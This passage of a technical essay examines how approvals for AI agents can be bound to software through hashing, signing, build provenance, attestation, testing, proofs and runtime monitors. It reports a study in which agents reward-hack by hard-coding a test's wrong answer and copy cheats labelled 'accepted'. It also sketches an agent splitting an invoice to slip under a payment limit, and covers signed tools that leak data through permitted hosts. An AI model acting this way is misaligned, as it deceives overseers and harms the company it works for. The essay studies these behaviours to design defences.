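1. A program starts from invoice-pay and follows every reference, including references inside the helper. It records the exact version of each instruction, file, package, tool, model and service that it finds.
2. It combines these records into one root hash. The hash also covers the connections between items, because calling a package directly can be riskier than calling it through a restricted helper.
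3. The user's grant stores the root hash with a limit on what the skill may do, a purpose and an expiry date.
4. When the agent prepares the payment, the system checks it against the grant and makes a reservation that works only once.
5. Just before the payment takes effect, the system follows every reference again and recomputes the root. If the root and the payment still match the grant, it uses up the reservation and releases the payment. If the helper has changed, it refuses or asks for a new approval.

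An ordinary Merkle tree can't handle two skills that call each other, because each skill's hash would depend on the other's. ClosureBound treats such skills as a group and hashes the group's contents and connections together.

The last check catches changes made between the earlier checks and use. Zhu and Wang tested the logic on 40 invented cases, 32 of them unsafe. A version that checked everything at preparation but not again at the end let 8 of the unsafe cases through. The full version blocked all 32 and handled the 8 harmless cases correctly. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases alongside the program, so the results show that the logic works as designed, not how well it would work with real skills.

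Finding every dependency may be the hardest part in practice. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills from Anthropic and OpenAI repositories. Of the 526 that included extra files, only 21 listed the full path of every file in their main instructions. Another 67 skills contained links to files outside their own folders. None had a field listing its dependencies, and the skill format doesn't require one. A program can search the folder for files that the instructions don't mention, but it's much harder to predict what a script will download when it runs.

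ClosureBound's guarantees depend on a complete list of dependencies. When the system detects a dependency it can't identify, it refuses the action, which is safe but could block many useful skills. If it never detects the dependency, the hash leaves it out. Online services are a particular problem because, as Zhu and Wang put it, "a stable URL does not prove an unchanged backend". They suggest accepting weaker evidence about a service for a task that only reads documents than for one that makes payments.

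### Memory and harmless edits

A hash that covers more files detects more changes, but the approval then needs renewal more often. In Hossen's repositories, a standing approval tied to the authority set would have needed renewal on 542 of 5,251 commits (about 10%). An approval tied to the main file would have needed renewal on 246, and a rule that matches only the command's text would never have needed it. The rate varied a lot by type of project, with about 2% of commits touching the authority set for policy files and 47% for reusable workflow steps.

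One in ten may be acceptable for a deployment that a team reviews anyway, but less so for a person who already answers dozens of prompts a day. The hash changes whether or not an edit matters, so many of the edits that trigger renewal are harmless, such as a corrected comment or a clearer label.

Memory is harder to cover because it changes during normal work. If the hash includes the assistant's notes, every new note ends the approval. But if the hash leaves them out, a fraudulent invoice could lead the assistant to save a note that a supplier has changed banks, and every later payment to that supplier would go to the wrong account while the root hash stayed the same.

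A company could divide the assistant's memory into two parts. Lasting facts that affect payments, such as suppliers' bank details, would go in a file that the hash covers and only a person can change. The assistant could keep its working notes outside the hash, as long as nothing in them could override the protected file. This would block the false bank details without requiring approval for every note. It works only if someone knows in advance which facts matter and the payment tool reads the protected file directly, not through the assistant.

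### Models that the customer can't hash

When another company hosts an agent's model, the customer can't hash its weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could secretly substitute a different model, perhaps to save money, and why customers would find it hard to detect the change.

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked whether unofficial resellers of well-known models were substituting other models. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones in depth. They also ran a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to carefully chosen questions with the answers of known models. Of the 24 endpoints they checked, each offering one model through one service, 11 failed. On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but about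 37% through the resellers.

The fingerprint test can make mistakes, and unofficial resellers are probably among those most likely to substitute models, so we can infer little from the results about how often major providers do it. The results still show that a reseller's name for a model is weak evidence of which model it is serving.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, where a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. The customer sends about 200 ordinary prompts, then uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the answers that are still far more surprising than expected and raises an alarm if there are too many.

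The researchers tested the method on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was below 7% on every one. They also simulated services that used another model for 10% of requests, in 16 combinations of models and settings. In 13 of these, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

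The method was least reliable when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. With short answers, it detected 10% substitution by one provider's copy of the older release only 33% of the time. In another setting, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This is a serious weakness for checking permissions, because a routine upgrade also swaps one release for another. Replacing the model for every request should be easier to detect, but the researchers didn't test that.

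The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so it works only if the developer has published them. Other tests check for changes in behaviour over time or for fingerprints in the answers, but Mei and colleagues note that providers can fake fingerprints. An audit of past answers also cannot establish which model will judge the next invoice.

### Checking a model by running it again

A customer with the weights could check a particular answer more directly by running the same model on the same input and comparing the results, but in practice these often differ. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that behaviour can't prove identity, because the same prompt can lead an agent to take materially different actions.

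Some of this variation is deliberate. A model usually assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the software picks one partly at random. But turning off the random choice doesn't remove all the variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs even though the software always picked the most likely token.

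Rounding causes much of the remaining variation. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 and 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. Real models use more digits, but they add so many numbers that the order can occasionally change which token gets the highest score. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests are in the batch.

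Karvonen and colleagues found a way to check answers despite this. The provider and the customer agree on a seed, a number that determines the random choices. The customer then runs the model on the provider's answer and checks whether each token is the one the model would have chosen with that seed. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and most of the others were close alternatives. The test could detect a heavily compressed version of the model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. For models with published weights, customers can do the check without the provider's help by asking for answers generated without random choices.

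Other researchers have tried to remove the variation. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs but reduced the amount of work the server could do by about 61.5%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the loss at about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) says that one request needing identical results can slow down every other request in its batch, and suggests that this is why providers have mostly used such methods for debugging and verification. Its own method runs the model normally, then checks the output and redoes any part that differs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026) lists several such methods, including versions in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for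 running models.

Cankaya argues that providers may not need to slow anything down. In tests on ordinary software, results were identical to the last bit when runs used the same type of processor, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between processors. The exception was some compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of the conditions rarely change, so a provider would mainly need to record the batch size at each step. A customer with the weights could then reproduce the calculation exactly, and any difference would mean the provider's account was wrong.

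Reproducing a model's output exactly requires a much more detailed record than a hash of the weights. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results can also change the output, even if every calculation is done in a fixed order. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) adds that two programs can each give consistent results that differ from the other's. An approval that depended on exact reproduction would therefore have to cover the software and hardware as well as the model, and it would lapse when the provider upgraded either one.

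Rerunning the accounts assistant's model could show that a different model had approved an invoice, but not that the invoice was fraudulent. If the approved model accepted a false account number the first time, an exact rerun would accept it again.

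## Signatures, build records and attestation

An approval tied to a hash stops applying whenever the software is updated, even if the update fixes a security flaw. An approval can cover later versions if it is tied instead to who makes the software or how they build it. If it is tied to the publisher, the company would accept next month's version of the payment tool without anyone reviewing its contents.

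Phones and computers already handle most updates this way. The drawback is that the principal approves versions that don't exist yet. In the first of the five changes to the accounts assistant, the payment tool's own operator ships the version that copies each invoice to an outside company, so that version would carry a valid signature from the right publisher.

### Keeping permissions through an update

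In code signing, a publisher hashes the parts of a program and signs the collected hashes. Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature*, a 2016 guide for Mac developers, calls these collected hashes a seal.

The grant needs to pin the publisher's key, which means storing the public key at the first approval and accepting later versions only if the matching private key signed them. A valid signature alone isn't enough, because a copycat can sign its own program too.

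Android does this for every app. According to Android's *How app updates work*, an update has to meet three conditions before it can replace an installed app:

- It has the same application ID, such as com.example.myapp.
- It has the same signing certificate, which contains the publisher's public key, or valid proof that the publisher has changed keys.
- Its version code, a number that developers raise with new releases, is no lower than the installed one.

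Sometimes the user also has to accept the update. An app that fails these checks can't take over the old app's data. To install it, the user would have to uninstall the old app, which erases the data.

When an app is updated, Android checks only that the same key signed the old and new versions. This stops a stranger from replacing an installed banking app, but it doesn't verify who the publisher is. According to Android's documentation, developers can create their own certificates without permission from any central authority, so the check doesn't help a user decide whether to trust the app in the first place.

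Apple's guide separates the initial policy, which determines whether a program gets access, from the tracking policy, which determines how the Mac recognizes the program later. Tracking usually relies on a rule called the designated requirement. For Apple's Mail program, the rule might be that Apple signed it and that its identifier is com.apple.Mail. Any program that meets the rule counts as Mail, "even if the binary executable is completely different". In Apple's current documentation, *Applying Code Requirements* still defines the designated requirement as the criteria for deciding whether code is the same code the checker has seen before.

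The Mac's security features apply the rule in different ways. The keychain, which stores passwords, lets an app keep using the items it created as long as the app meets its designated requirement, even if the developer issued the certificate themselves. The firewall tracks apps in the same way, but it prompts the user first if the certificate doesn't trace back to a trusted authority. Gatekeeper, which blocks apps from unidentified developers, evaluates each request separately. A company could likewise investigate a payment tool's publisher thoroughly before the first approval and check only the signature after that.

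Publishers sometimes replace a key, for example because they fear it was stolen. Since Android 9, they can sign the new certificate with the old key. Android's *APK signature scheme v3* describes the resulting list of certificates, each signed with the key before it, which lets a phone that has only the oldest certificate accept the newest. The list shows that control passed from one key to another, but not why. If a developer sells an app along with its key, the buyer's updates pass the same checks, and users may never learn about the sale.

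### New powers in a signed update

The same publisher can also request more access in the next version. If a payment tool's new version requests access to the suppliers' mailbox, a matching signature is a poor reason to allow it, because the finance manager agreed only to payments.

Android partly makes this mistake. It groups related permissions, and once a user grants an app one permission in a group, later versions of the app can receive others from that group without a prompt. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, give the example of a login app that reads text messages to find one-time codes. An update could request permission to send messages, and the phone would grant it without telling the user.

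The researchers compared successive versions of 2.24 million Android apps. In 17% of them, a later version added a permission from a group that the app already used. Android could grant these additions silently, but only if the user had already approved something in the same group. When the researchers installed test apps on phones running Android 16, the phones granted the additions without a prompt in every group of sensitive permissions.

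Most of this expansion is probably innocent. Apps that at least 20 antivirus programs flagged as malicious were more likely to expand in this way, but their odds were only 1.35 times those of other apps. Google groups permissions to spare users repeated prompts, which is a real concern given how readily people approve prompts.

Akanji and colleagues also tested a milder remedy, an app that notifies the user when an update silently gains a permission. On one phone, it reported 23 such events in 96 days, about one every four days. People might read notices that arrive this rarely, though a test on one phone can't establish that they would. For an agent's tools, it is probably better to let routine updates through on the publisher's signature and ask the user again only when a new version requests a power that the grant doesn't list.

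### Old software with a valid signature

A signature stays valid after the publisher finds a flaw in the software. An attacker who controls a download server can offer an old version with a known flaw (a rollback attack) or keep offering the same version after a fix is released, so that the customer never learns of the fix (a freeze attack). Android's version rule prevents rollback attacks on an installed app but not freeze attacks.

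The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that addresses both. It divides the publisher's authority among four roles, which TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes:

- The root role lists the keys for every role and sets how many of them must sign.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the files that customers download. It can delegate some files to other parties.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all the targets records, so that an attacker can't combine files from different dates.
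- The timestamp role signs the hash of the latest snapshot record. It signs again at regular intervals, and each signature soon expires.

The payment tool's updater would fetch the timestamp record first. If the record points to a new snapshot, the updater follows it to the targets record, downloads the tool and checks its hash against that record. If the old timestamp expires before a new one arrives, the updater can detect a problem, even if it can't get the update.

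Dividing the roles also limits what a thief can do with one key. The timestamp key usually has to be on an online server, where thieves are most likely to reach it. But that key alone can't authorize a malicious file, because customers also require a record that contains the file's hash and is signed by the targets role. The publisher can keep the more powerful keys offline and require signatures from, for example, two of three people.

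TUF's *Security* page states that trust "should expire if it is not renewed". A grant could apply this principle by suspending the payment tool when the company can no longer confirm that it has the current version. An ordinary network fault would sometimes stop payments, so this rule makes more sense for a payment tool than for a calendar.

### Recording how the software was built

A publisher can unknowingly sign a malicious program if attackers tamper with it before it is signed. For example, attackers broke into the build environment of CCleaner, a popular cleanup program, and added a backdoor to a version that users downloaded more than two million times.

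A signed record of the build (its provenance) makes such tampering harder. One of the earlier systems is in-toto, which Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, presented at a security conference. For the payment tool, it could work like this:

1. The person in charge of the project writes a layout. It lists the steps for producing the tool (writing the code, testing it and building the program) and the keys of the people or machines that may carry out each step. It also requires the build to use exactly the files that the developers produced. The owner signs the layout and sets an expiry date.
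2. A developer finishes the code and signs a record called a link, which contains the hash of each file.
3. A test server runs the tests and signs a link with the command and the results.
4. A build server turns the code into a program and signs a link with the hashes of the files it used and of the program it produced.
5. Before installing the program, the company's software checks that the right owner signed the layout and that it hasn't expired. It then checks that an authorized party signed a link for every step and that the hashes match from one step to the next. It also runs any further inspections that the layout requires. If anything fails, it refuses to install the program.

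Suppose an attacker swaps a source file on its way to the build server. The server records the swapped file's hash, which doesn't match the one in the developer's link, and the installation stops. But an attacker who controls the build server and its key can record the correct source files and still produce a malicious program.

Torres-Arias and Cappos (2019), in *in-toto security self-assessment*, describe what a thief could do with each key. The test server's key would let a thief fake test results, the build server's key would let them supply a tampered program, and the project owner's key would let them substitute an entirely different layout. Torres-Arias and Cappos recommend keeping the owner's key offline. They also note that in-toto doesn't set standards for the steps themselves, so a layout that doesn't require a security review can pass every check.

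SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how hard a build record is to forge. SLSA's *Build* page describes four levels:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of what built the package, by what process and from what main source. It helps to catch honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code, but anyone can forge it.
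- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to produce and sign the record, which protects the package from tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing key away from the publisher's own build scripts. Forging a record then takes an exploit beyond the ability of most attackers.

The record is useful only to someone who knows what it should contain. SLSA recommends checking that the platform's signature is valid, that the platform is on a trusted list, and that the build settings match the expected ones. A grant could therefore cover any version of the payment tool that a named platform built at level 3 from the publisher's official repository. It would cover ordinary new releases but not a program that someone built on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen password.

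All these records need signatures, and developers are often bad at looking after keys. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them use an online login instead:

1. The developer's software creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, with a token from a login provider that identifies the developer or an automated release process.
2. The authority verifies the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for a short time.
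3. The software signs the package and discards the private key.
4. It adds the package's hash, the signature and the certificate to a public log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones.

A grant can pin the identity of the publisher's release process instead of a key. But anyone who takes over the publisher's login can obtain a genuine certificate, because the certificate authority accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as proof of ownership, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. A publisher watching the public log can see the thief's signature, though the log can't prevent it. This is why Sigstore's *Threat Model* calls monitoring critical.

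The table compares what each kind of statement asserts.

| Statement | What the signer asserts | Whom the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | We released exactly these bytes | The publisher and anyone who can use its key |
| TUF records | These files are current and belong together | The holders of enough keys for each role |
| in-toto links | We carried out these steps on these files | The layout's owner and everyone who carried out a step |
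| SLSA provenance | This platform built this program from this source | The build platform and the people who control the source |
| Sigstore certificate | The signer had logged in under this identity | The login provider, Sigstore's authority and whoever monitors the log |

None of the signers claims that the software is harmless. A developer who puts a backdoor in the official source code can still get an accurate level 3 build record for the software.

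### Signed models and skills

Signing has spread to AI models and agent skills further than build records have. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A large model can have dozens of files, so the tool hashes each one and signs the list of hashes. The publisher can sign through Sigstore or with its own key. NVIDIA began signing the models in its public catalogue the same year.

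*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) cites a signed catalogue of skills that NVIDIA also runs. A signed skill needs the same care about dependencies as a hashed one.

Build records are harder to adapt to models. SLSA 1.2, the current version, has tracks for source code and builds but none for training. A trainer could sign a list of the data and code used to train a model. With ordinary software, a sceptic can sometimes rebuild the program from its source and compare the hashes. Training a large model again would be very expensive and would probably produce slightly different weights, so the customer mostly has to trust the trainer. Even with an accurate list, the customer wouldn't know how the model judges invoices.

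A signed model file also doesn't directly help a company that uses the model over the internet and never receives the file.

### Proving what a machine is running

Remote attestation gives such a customer evidence about what a distant machine has loaded. It relies on a security chip, or a protected part of the main processor, that holds a private key which the machine's owner can't normally extract. In a typical version, the steps are these:

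1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it.
2. The hardware combines each hash with a stored value: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece). Software can add to this value but can't set it to a number of its choice, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading.
3. The customer sends the machine a random number.
4. The hardware signs the stored value and the random number together. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.
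5. The customer checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate and compares the stored value with the one for the approved software.

The hardware can also sign a public key that the approved software has just created. The customer encrypts the invoices with this key, so only that software can read them. Without this step, a dishonest provider could show the customer a genuine report from one machine and process the invoices on another.

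Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a deployed example, launched in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers whose software appears in a public log can decrypt it. Apple also publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect.

The phone compares exact hashes, but the user's permission doesn't end when Apple updates the servers. Apple adds the new release to the log, and phones accept it without asking the user. In effect, the user has approved any release that Apple is willing to publish. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so it could still publish a bad release, but only where researchers could find it. This protects the user much better than trusting a model's name does, as long as researchers keep looking.

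Attestation usually covers what a machine loaded, so the reported value stays the same if an attacker exploits a flaw in approved software while it is running. Apple's signing guide mentions the same weakness in Gatekeeper, which can't evaluate code that an attacker injects after a program has started.

The hardware can fail too. In TEE.fail (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel hardware, which let them forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outside hacker usually lacks. But the provider has that access, and is often the party the customer wants to check.

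### Certifying a property instead of a hash

Hash-based attestation requires someone to approve every update. In 2004 Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation as an alternative. They also objected that reporting exact hashes reveals a user's whole configuration and lets a service shut out competitors' software, even if it is just as secure.

In property-based attestation, the customer asks whether the machine has a certain property. A trusted evaluator examines a version of the software in advance and signs a certificate stating that software with this hash has a property such as "deletes each invoice after processing it". The hardware still measures the software, but the customer only has to learn that a valid certificate covers it. Some versions of the scheme can prove this without revealing the hash.

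Suppose the company grants access to any invoice service with that property. When the provider releases a new version, the evaluator examines it and issues another certificate, and the grant continues. If the new version keeps copies of the invoices, the evaluator should refuse to certify it, and the grant stops applying. This grant is much closer to what the finance manager cares about than one tied to a hash or a publisher's name.

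However, someone has to establish the property for every release. If a full review takes a month, the provider either waits a month to repair a flaw or runs the repaired release without a certificate. The evaluator can also make mistakes, so the scheme needs a quick way to withdraw certificates. A single word such as "secure" can hide much disagreement about what the evaluator checked.

This approach works better for properties that an evaluator can check by reading code, such as whether a service writes invoices to disk or can contact any host apart from the bank. An evaluator cannot read a model's weights in the same way to certify that it will recognize forged invoices. A certificate for that would have to rely on test results, and would be only as reliable as the tests.

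SLSA 1.2 has a similar but more limited feature, a common format for what it calls verified properties, which are facts about software that its source and build levels don't cover. Programs can check these claims more easily in a shared format, but establishing that the claims are true is still just as hard.

### Hidden code under a valid signature

Every method so far works poorly when the publisher is dishonest or has unknowingly released malicious code. Aun and colleagues point out that a signature covers a hidden routine just as it covers the code around it. They cite XZ, a widely used compression program whose 2024 backdoor shipped in releases signed by one of its maintainers.

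The researchers wrote 52 signed updates for MCP servers. Each did its advertised job but also contained code for leaking private data. Inspection before installation didn't help much. A scan of the code flagged only one of the 52 once the researchers disguised the leaking code, and a short trial with decoy data flagged 28.

A common next defence is a destination allowlist, which lets a tool contact only certain hosts. A text-recognition tool, for example, might be allowed to contact only the service that reads scanned documents. The researchers used a language model to generate 91 further variants of a harmful tool and tested an allowlist against them. The allowlist stopped all 71 variants that tried to send data to an attacker's own host, but none of the 20 that put private data into requests to a permitted host.

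The 71 and 20 depend on how the researchers generated the variants, so the overall 78% rate isn't an estimate of how well allowlists work in practice. The split between the two groups is more informative, because an allowlist controls where a tool sends data but not which data it sends. A more careful version of the same list wouldn't have caught the 20.

Aun and colleagues propose controlling what data each tool can access. Suppose a tool receives an invoice and a salary sheet but may send only the invoice to a text-recognition service. Their system starts two temporary copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data. The first copy receives only the invoice and can send requests to the service. The second receives both documents and can return a result to the agent, but the system never delivers its requests to the service. The system deletes both copies after the call,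 so a tool can't save a salary sheet from one call and leak it in the next.

They compared this design with other defences in 51 attack cases, three times each. The first four rows add one defence at a time.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check with a pinned publisher key | 114 |
| Also labels the tool's replies by sensitivity | 108 |
| Also limits the tool's files and destinations | 51 |
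| Also starts the tool afresh for each call | 15 |
| New design, but with all the data in one copy | 9 |
| New design, with only permitted data in each copy | 0 |

The new design also leaked nothing detectable in the 91 generated variants. The researchers wrote or generated all the harmful tools themselves. They checked for leaks by planting random markers in the private data and searching for them in what each destination received, so they would have missed a leak in a form that the search didn't recognize. The researchers also prove that the design prevents such leaks whatever the tool's code does, if the isolation works and nobody uses timing to send signals. This proof is a better reason than the tests to expect the result to hold for other tools.

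The delay is fairly short. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took about 97. Labeling which destinations may receive which data is harder, because the system enforces the labels even when they are wrong.

The method also requires the company to run the tool itself. If the payment tool runs on its operator's server, the company can't make clean copies of it and can only limit what it sends there and where the replies may go. The design also restricts only disclosure. A payment tool on the company's own machine couldn't pass invoices to an outside company, but it could still change the account number in an order to the bank, because the bank is allowed to receive payment orders.

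## Tested and monitored behaviour

The finance manager wants the assistant to pay genuine invoices, once each, to the right accounts and within the limit, and probably doesn't care which model reads the invoices or what the assistant's hash is. The company could try to approve that behaviour directly, so that the permission covers any agent that behaves that way, whatever its name or contents. The assistant would keep its permission after an update that left its judgement intact, but lose it if an update made it easier to fool. The case for this is strong, because names, hashes and signatures matter to an overseer mostly as clues to how an agent will act.

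Nobody can tell from an agent's files how it will behave. A program can quickly compute a hash of the files, but what the assistant does next March depends on which invoices arrive and what else it has read by then. The enforcement point therefore needs something else it can check, which could be the agent's test results, a mathematical proof about its program, or a monitor that keeps any agent within fixed rules while it runs.

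### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the company gives the assistant 300 test invoices, some of them forged, and it handles every one correctly. If the assistant fails on each invoice with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is:

(1 − p)^300

An assistant that mishandles one invoice in a hundred would still have about a 4.9% chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean runs, because at any higher rate a clean result would have less than a 5% chance. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately this bound.

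A 1% failure rate means about 10 failures in the next 1,000 similar invoices. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs are too few to show it. The company would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation also holds only if the company runs the test once. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the system prompt, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and keeps one that passes. The chance that at least one version passes is about 63%, so a pass is weak evidence. The company can solve this problem by testing the chosen version again on fresh invoices.

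An approval based on tests has to record the version of the agent, the test invoices, the conditions, the number of runs and failures, and the pass mark. When a new version arrives, the company can repeat the test and continue the grant if the results are good enough, without asking the finance manager to review any code. But a provider can replace a hosted model without notice, so the company may not know that there is a new version to test. Old results also become weaker evidence as the agent's work changes.

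### Right once and right every time

Running ten invoices thirty times each measures how much the assistant varies on those ten. It gives no information about how the assistant handles other kinds of invoice, as running 300 different invoices could.

On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of financial audit tasks, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of the time on a single run and passed 44% of the tasks on all eight runs. If it had the same 69% chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs only about 5% of the time. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and it never passed about 13% of all the tasks. If a company tested its assistant repeatedly on a few easy invoices, the assistant could get a perfect score, and the company could miss a kind of invoice that it nearly always gets wrong.

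Repeating each test is still worthwhile, because models with the same pass rate on a single run can differ in consistency. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, passed 29% of the time on a single run. GLM-5.2 passed 16% of the tasks on all eight runs, but Kimi K3 passed practically none.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

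The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop comes from compounding, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only about 89% of the time. An assistant that pays invoices all month faces the same compounding, so the lower figure is closer to what the finance manager needs to know.

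Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The kind of error may be more useful to the company. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. This is a reason to test the assistant on scanned invoices separately from typed ones.

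*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) also separates consistency across repeated runs of one prompt from consistency across versions of the prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. If a model's results are unstable in either way, its score won't predict its behaviour even inside the test.

### An agent that cheats in company

A test result applies to conditions like those of the test. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that one change to an agent's surroundings can reverse its behaviour even when its model and the rule it must follow stay the same.

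Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told them not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer.

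When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. The share that cheated was 94% among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat and 4% among those whose file contained only honest work.

The label explains part of this. In one experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% after Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who hadn't read it. But rejection didn't stop the copying. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then looked at the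 record still cheated. They may have learned a method from the record as well as taking it as permission.

Models differed a lot in how they responded to an accepted cheat. With one in the file, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, so the effect isn't inevitable, though Vaid tested only one of Anthropic's models.

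The setting also made cheating unusually tempting, because honest work could never pass. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

The accounts assistant might face a similar danger from a payment log that it shares with other agents. Suppose one of them splits a $900 invoice into two $450 payments, and the payment service marks both as accepted because each is under $500. The assistant has passed 300 tests on its own, and its files haven't changed, but it now has an example of an agent breaking a rule successfully. Nobody has tested whether agents copy this trick. Still, a company that plans to use the assistant alongside other agents should test it that way, with some accepted violations in the log. Vaid makes a similar recommendation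 for evaluations of new models.

Models may also act differently when they recognize a test. The company can make its tests more realistic, but it can't test every situation the assistant will face.

### Proof in place of trust

A proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody thought to test. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) used this idea to let an operating system run code from strangers. The host system publishes a safety policy, the programmer supplies a formal proof that the code obeys it, and the host checks the proof before running the code. They called the code and its proof together "proof-carrying code".

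In one of their examples, the core of an operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry has a tag and a value. A user's code may read both, but may change the value only if the tag isn't zero. A small program for this service might have four steps:

1. Read the tag.
2. If the tag is zero, go to step 4.
3. Write a new value.
4. Stop.

The host works backwards through the program to find out what must be true for it to be safe. Step 4 requires nothing. Step 3 requires permission to write the value, but because of step 2, the program needs that permission only when the tag isn't zero. Step 1 requires permission to read the tag. The program is therefore safe if it may read the tag and, when the tag isn't zero, may write the value. The policy grants exactly these permissions, so the proof is short. If the author deleted step 2, the program would need permission to write the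 value whatever the tag was. The policy doesn't grant that, so no valid proof would exist.

With proof-carrying code, the host doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Necula criticizes signatures in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. If someone alters the program, the proof will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. Accepting a program on the basis of a proof therefore comes closer than accepting any signature to approving a way of acting, regardless of the code that produces it.

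Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed without further checks. The filters contained no loops, which make proofs harder because someone has to state a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats.

Producing the proofs was the main obstacle to wider use, but it is probably a smaller one now that AI has helped produce computer-checked proofs in advanced mathematics. For an AI agent, the harder problem is stating what the proof should establish. "Writes only to permitted memory" has an exact meaning for a packet filter, but "pays only genuine invoices" does not, because whether an invoice is genuine depends on facts outside the computer, such as whether the paper was delivered.

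This kind of proof is also poorly suited to the model itself. A packet filter has a few dozen instructions, each with a clear effect on the result, whereas a model has billions of numbers, and no short list of them corresponds to a rule about invoices. Someone could prove that the software running the model never writes outside its own memory, but that would not establish which invoices the model accepts.

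The ordinary code around the model is a more promising target for proof than the model itself. A payment gateway that checks an order's amount against a $500 limit and its account against an approved list is about as simple as a packet filter. A proof that the gateway never releases an order outside those limits would hold whichever model sent the order.

### What watching and halting can enforce

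With such a gateway, the company no longer has to predict the agent's behaviour. It can approve a set of rules and let any agent act under them. A monitor checks each step before the agent takes it and stops the agent if the step would break a rule.

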